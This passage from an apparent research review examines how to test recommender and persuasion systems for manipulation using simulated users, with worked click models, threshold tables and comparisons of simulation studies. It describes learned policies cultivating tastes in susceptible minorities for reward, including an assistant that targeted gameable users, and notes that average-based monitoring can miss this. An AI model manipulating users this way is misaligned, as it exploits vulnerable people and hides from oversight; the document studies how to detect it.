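Real readers presumably differ in how easily their tastes change. Suppose some are susceptible, with *d* = 0.1, and the rest are immovable, so their click rate on B stories stays at 0.2. At a horizon of 20, always showing B gets 15.2 clicks from a susceptible reader and 4 from an immovable one. Always showing A gets 10 from either.

If the policy must treat everyone alike and a share *s* of readers is susceptible, B is the better choice only if

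15.2*s* + 4(1 − *s*) > 10

which requires *s* to be above 54%.

Simulating only the average reader avoids this complication but can give the wrong answer in either direction. If 40% of readers are susceptible, the average gain per showing is 0.04. A simulated population in which everyone gains 0.04 earns 11.5 clicks with B, so the policy would cultivate it. The actual mixture earns 0.4 × 15.2 + 0.6 × 4 = 8.5, so the policy should not. The results differ because susceptible readers quickly reach the maximum of 0.9 and stop gaining, while the average reader keeps gaining for most of the 20 steps.

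The opposite error occurs when susceptible readers are rare and the policy can recognise them. If only 2% are susceptible, the average reader gains 0.002 per showing and the break-even horizon is 301 steps, which looks harmless. But a policy that can tell the two groups apart gains 5.2 clicks from each susceptible reader and loses nothing on the others. It will cultivate B in the susceptible group however small that group is, just as the assistant in Williams and colleagues' study targeted the 2% of its users who were gameable. Average clicks per reader rise only from 10 to 10.1, so a platform that monitors averages could easily miss the change.

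A policy without a reliable cue has to show readers B stories to find out who is susceptible. If it could observe expected clicks exactly, two B stories would be enough, because the second earns 0.3 clicks from a susceptible reader and 0.2 from an immovable one. The trial loses 0.6 clicks for each immovable reader, so it increases total clicks if more than about 10% of readers are susceptible.

| What the policy can do at horizon 20 | Share of susceptible readers above which cultivating B pays |
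|---|---|
| Treat everyone alike | 54% |
| Test each reader with two B stories | 10% |
| Recognise susceptible readers from the start | Any share |

A longer horizon lowers the middle threshold. Over 100 steps, each susceptible reader yields 37.2 extra clicks, and testing readers for susceptibility increases total clicks if more than 1.6% of them are susceptible. The threshold would be higher on a real platform, which sees only whether each person clicked and would need more trials to tell the groups apart. Whether a minority is at risk depends on its size, the horizon and what the system can observe, so anyone testing for manipulation has to vary all three.

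*Influencing Bandits* (2024) studies recommenders that deliberately shape the preferences of a population with two types of user, but it leaves the harder case, in which the recommender cannot see a user's type, to later work. *Understanding Longitudinal Dynamics of Recommender Systems with Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation* (Adomavicius, Leitner and colleagues, 2021) notes that platforms built for reinforcement learning, such as RecSim, are typically not ideal for modelling complex and varied populations. It recommends agent-based models, in which designers give each simulated person their own characteristics and rules and observe how the whole population changes over time.

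### Four simulations that nobody can compare

When research groups make different assumptions, it is hard to tell why their results differ. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) examined four simulations of filter bubbles, in which people see an increasingly narrow range of content that matches their existing tastes. Chaney and colleagues had attributed the narrowing to the feedback loop between the recommender and its data, as had Mansoury and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues had attributed it to users, whose preference for an item grew each time they interacted with it. In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019), users were also the cause, and recommendations prevented some of the narrowing that would have happened without them.

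Only the last two simulations gave users biases of this kind, but Winecoff and colleagues warn against attributing the disagreement to the user models, because the four studies also measured different things.

| Simulation | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | Overlap between the items that pairs of users consumed |
| Mansoury and colleagues | Change from each user's initial preferences, and the difference between male and female users |
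| Jiang and colleagues | Change within one user over time |
| *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* | Distance between the items that one user consumed at successive steps |

The last of these studies also measured overlap between users, in a similar way to Chaney and colleagues, and it too found that recommendations made users more alike. A recommender may therefore broaden what each person consumes while making people more similar to one another. But the simulations also differed in their items, rules for user behaviour and recommenders, so readers cannot combine the rest of the results, even with a shared measure.

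Winecoff and colleagues' best evidence comes from their attempt to reproduce two earlier simulations. Both original reports were highly detailed, yet reproducing the main findings took months of trial and error. In one of the two studies, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the most similar other user and measured how much the items the two had consumed overlapped. They then compared this overlap with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knows everyone's true preferences. They chose the pairs using the algorithm's estimates of users' preferences, but Winecoff and colleagues at first assumed that the pairs should be based on true preferences. The difference was one line of code among hundreds.

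With the original line, every recommender made users more alike than the ideal one did, but with the changed line, two common types of recommender made them less alike than the ideal one did. Both ways of choosing pairs are reasonable, so a reader who saw only one set of results would have no reason to doubt the conclusion drawn from them.

*Simulation as Experiment* is a short position paper about a handful of studies, and the changed line concerned the measurement, not how users change. But tests for manipulation have the same problem. Kasirzadeh and Evans' learner provoked its users, while Sparr's click-rewarded learner did not. The experiments used different content, learners and user models, so nobody can be sure why the results differed.

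In a more recent pair of papers, one research group changed its conclusion. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) reported that the feedback loop in online shopping increased the diversity of what individuals bought. Four months later, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) found that this increase appears only when final results are compared across populations that follow recommendations at different rates. When the group fixed this rate and measured diversity over the course of the simulation, individual diversity fell with every recommender they tested, in both shopping and music data. The two papers modeled users' choices in essentially the same way, and the conclusion changed because the second paper compared the results differently.

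Winecoff and colleagues recommend a few core measures for most studies, along with open code and standard implementations. Said (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, reviewed 51 papers from a conference track on reproducibility between 2020 and 2025. He found better transparency and documentation but little effect on the variety of methods, since the papers relied on a limited set of datasets, algorithms and evaluation protocols.

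### Users designed to be extreme

One reply to these criticisms is that a simulated user does not have to resemble a real person. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, a paper by researchers at Google and Virginia Tech, uses simulated users to separate a recommender's own tendencies from those of its users, and to find bad experiences that are unlikely but possible. In the paper's example, even if only a few people are susceptible to skipping meals for dessert, it is worth knowing whether a food recommender would encourage them.

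The test users are therefore very simple. The "lazy" user always takes the top recommendation, and the "uniform" user picks from the list at random. Neither has any preferences, so any trend in what they consume must come from the recommender. Other users strongly prefer popular items or strongly dislike them.

The researchers tried these users on a recommender trained on a million film ratings from MovieLens and on a large commercial recommender. In the commercial system, each user started with one random item, which on average was at about the 50th percentile of popularity. The first item that uniform users chose was on average 33.5 percentile points more popular than the starting item. Popularity then declined slightly on average, although it rose for 41% of these users. Users who strongly disliked popular items still ended up with moderately popular ones. A test covering only one step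 would have detected the initial jump towards popular items but not the later changes.

This approach avoids two of the problems with simulated users. The claim doesn't depend on lazy users being common, because it is only about what the recommender would do with one. The recommender also cannot have learned to exploit flaws in the test users, because it did not train on them. The researchers held its parameters fixed during each run and updated only its estimate of the user.

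A test with users whose tastes never change shows which items the recommender favours, but not whether changing users' tastes would increase its reward. A tester could add extreme preference dynamics, such as a user whose taste for an item reaches its maximum after one showing, and train a policy on that user. The result would show what the policy can learn, but its realism would be open to question because the policy would be responding to a rule that the designers invented. If the policy leaves even the most susceptible user alone, that is reassuring, provided that training could have found the incentive. If the policy exploits that user, the designers can then weaken the susceptibility to find the point at which the behaviour disappears.

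### Studies that changed the simulated user

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained the same recommender under several models of preference dynamics and reported whether it manipulated users under each. Several did something similar, and most of those found that the choice of user model matters.

The clearest example is *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, which tested six persuaders on three simulated people. Five persuaders were leading language models. The sixth was a program that repeated the same sentence every turn, either "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the proposition. Two of the simulated people were prompted language models, one of which also received a description of how its beliefs were connected. The third updated its beliefs with an explicit Bayesian network.

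| Simulated person | Rank of the repetitive program among six persuaders |
|---|---|
| Prompted language model | 2nd |
| Prompted language model with a description of its beliefs | 1st |
| Bayesian network | 6th |

In one case, the repetitive program moved the first simulated person's belief that governments should have the right to censor the internet from 3% to 92%, while GPT-5 left it at 3%. A persuader trained against either language model might well have learned to repeat itself. The researchers treat the ranking that puts the repetitive program last as the realistic one, which is plausible, but the people in their study talked to GPT-5 and not to the repetitive program. The network also predicted individual people's beliefs only marginally better than the prompted models did. The experiment therefore shows that the ranking depends on the simulator, but gives weaker evidence about which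 ranking is right. Liu and colleagues varied the simulator less when they tested their persuader on new persuadees, because those were all language models too.

*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) compared three ways a user could react to a fixed recommendation policy. A user who kept clicking at the same rate drifted furthest from their original opinion. One who gradually clicked less always returned to it, and one who adjusted their clicking to limit the drift stayed within that limit. The three users ranked the same by drift at every strength of influence tested, although weaker influence made the differences smaller. Because the policy was fixed, the experiment cannot show whether a trained policy would have learned to shift the more cautious users' opinions despite their reactions.

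*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) compared numerical opinion rules with users simulated by language models. The simulations started with two groups of 20 users holding opposite opinions and varied how densely each group was connected internally. Three standard families of numerical rules, including the Friedkin–Johnsen model, predict that this density makes no difference to polarization under the conditions studied, but it did make a difference when GPT-4.1-mini simulated the users. Among simulated users who disagreed with a message, adding a dismissive sentence to it reduced the share who moved towards the sender from 53% to 27%. A numerical rule would treat the two messages as identical.

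However, replacing the formulas with language models introduced some bias. Averaged over all combinations of opinions, DeepSeek's simulated users drifted slightly against the topic under discussion, GPT-4.1-mini's drifted slightly in favour, and GPT-4o-mini's drifted in neither direction. More generally, *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) treats the simulated user as part of the measuring apparatus, whose own behaviour affects the results. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), changing only the model that played a retail customer shifted the same agent's success rate by almost nine percentage points.

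Smaller changes to a simulator usually have smaller effects. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* reports only moderate variation in performance across ten wordings of its simulator's prompts. But all ten wordings defined the task in the same way, and in Chen and colleagues' experiment, switching a model's role from poster to observer had a far larger effect.

### Reporting where manipulation appears

Ekstrand (2021), in *Multiversal Simulacra*, recommends changing a simulation's assumptions and running it again. If a measure stays stable across a range of plausible assumptions, getting them exactly right matters less. If modest changes alter it substantially, researchers should treat results that rely on it as highly tentative. For a manipulation test, this means training the same learner under several models of how preferences change. Mere exposure, biased assimilation and satiation would be a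 good starting set, because they predict different responses to repetition.

Within each model, the tester should also vary the parameters. Davidson and Ye ran all their simulations with users who were highly susceptible to recommendations (0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1), then repeated them with a susceptibility of 0.2. The recommender's effect was much smaller at the lower value, but the overall patterns were similar. Testing only two values cannot show the level of susceptibility at which an effect begins. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* went further, simulating 100 populations of 100 users for every combination of parameters.

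Every set of runs also needs the control that Kasirzadeh and Evans proposed, in which users cannot change. In the two-topic feed, that means setting *d* to zero. A policy that still favours B then has not learned to cultivate a taste, and the likely cause is poor training or an error in the code. The control should also expose users to the same amount of content. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues found that recommendations raised a measure of polarization by 0.05 to 0.12, from 0.64 without them. But recommendations also made users see more posts, and when the researchers stopped each run at the same number of views, the increase was 0.04 to 0.08.

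The tester should preregister the measure, the comparison policy, the parameter ranges and the result that would count as manipulation. The changed line in Winecoff and colleagues' replication shows why, since a researcher who had seen both results could have chosen either. Even a tester with no intention to mislead who tries ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Preregistration prevents the choice of measure from depending on the result, though it does not ensure that the measure is a good one.

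The final report should then show which assumptions in the range lead to manipulation. For the two-topic feed with a maximum of 0.9, the table gives the extra clicks from always showing B instead of A. A positive number means there is an incentive to manipulate users.

| Gain per showing, *d* | Horizon 5 | Horizon 10 | Horizon 20 | Horizon 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | −1.5 | −3.0 | −6.0 | −12.0 |
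| 0.02 | −1.3 | −2.1 | −2.2 | +3.4 |
| 0.05 | −1.0 | −0.8 | +2.8 | +10.8 |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | +1.2 | +5.2 | +13.2 |

A reader who later learns from an experiment with people that *d* is around 0.02 can look up the answer without running the simulation again. Ekstrand calls such results response curves and recommends them for this reason. *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026) is a published example from opinion dynamics. It ran 1,024 scenarios 36 times each and found that recommendations based on users' opinions favoured one route to polarization, in which the network splits into separate groups before opinions move apart. This happened mainly when social influence and people's tendency to change their connections were about equally strong. One parameter stayed fixed, so the results cover only part of the possible range.

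Such a map doesn't give the probability of manipulation. Six of the 16 cells in the table are positive, but that share depends on which settings the table includes. Adding columns for horizons of 60 and 80 would raise it from 37.5% to half without changing anything about readers. A forecast would require measurements of how fast real tastes change, how much people differ and how far ahead the deployed system plans.
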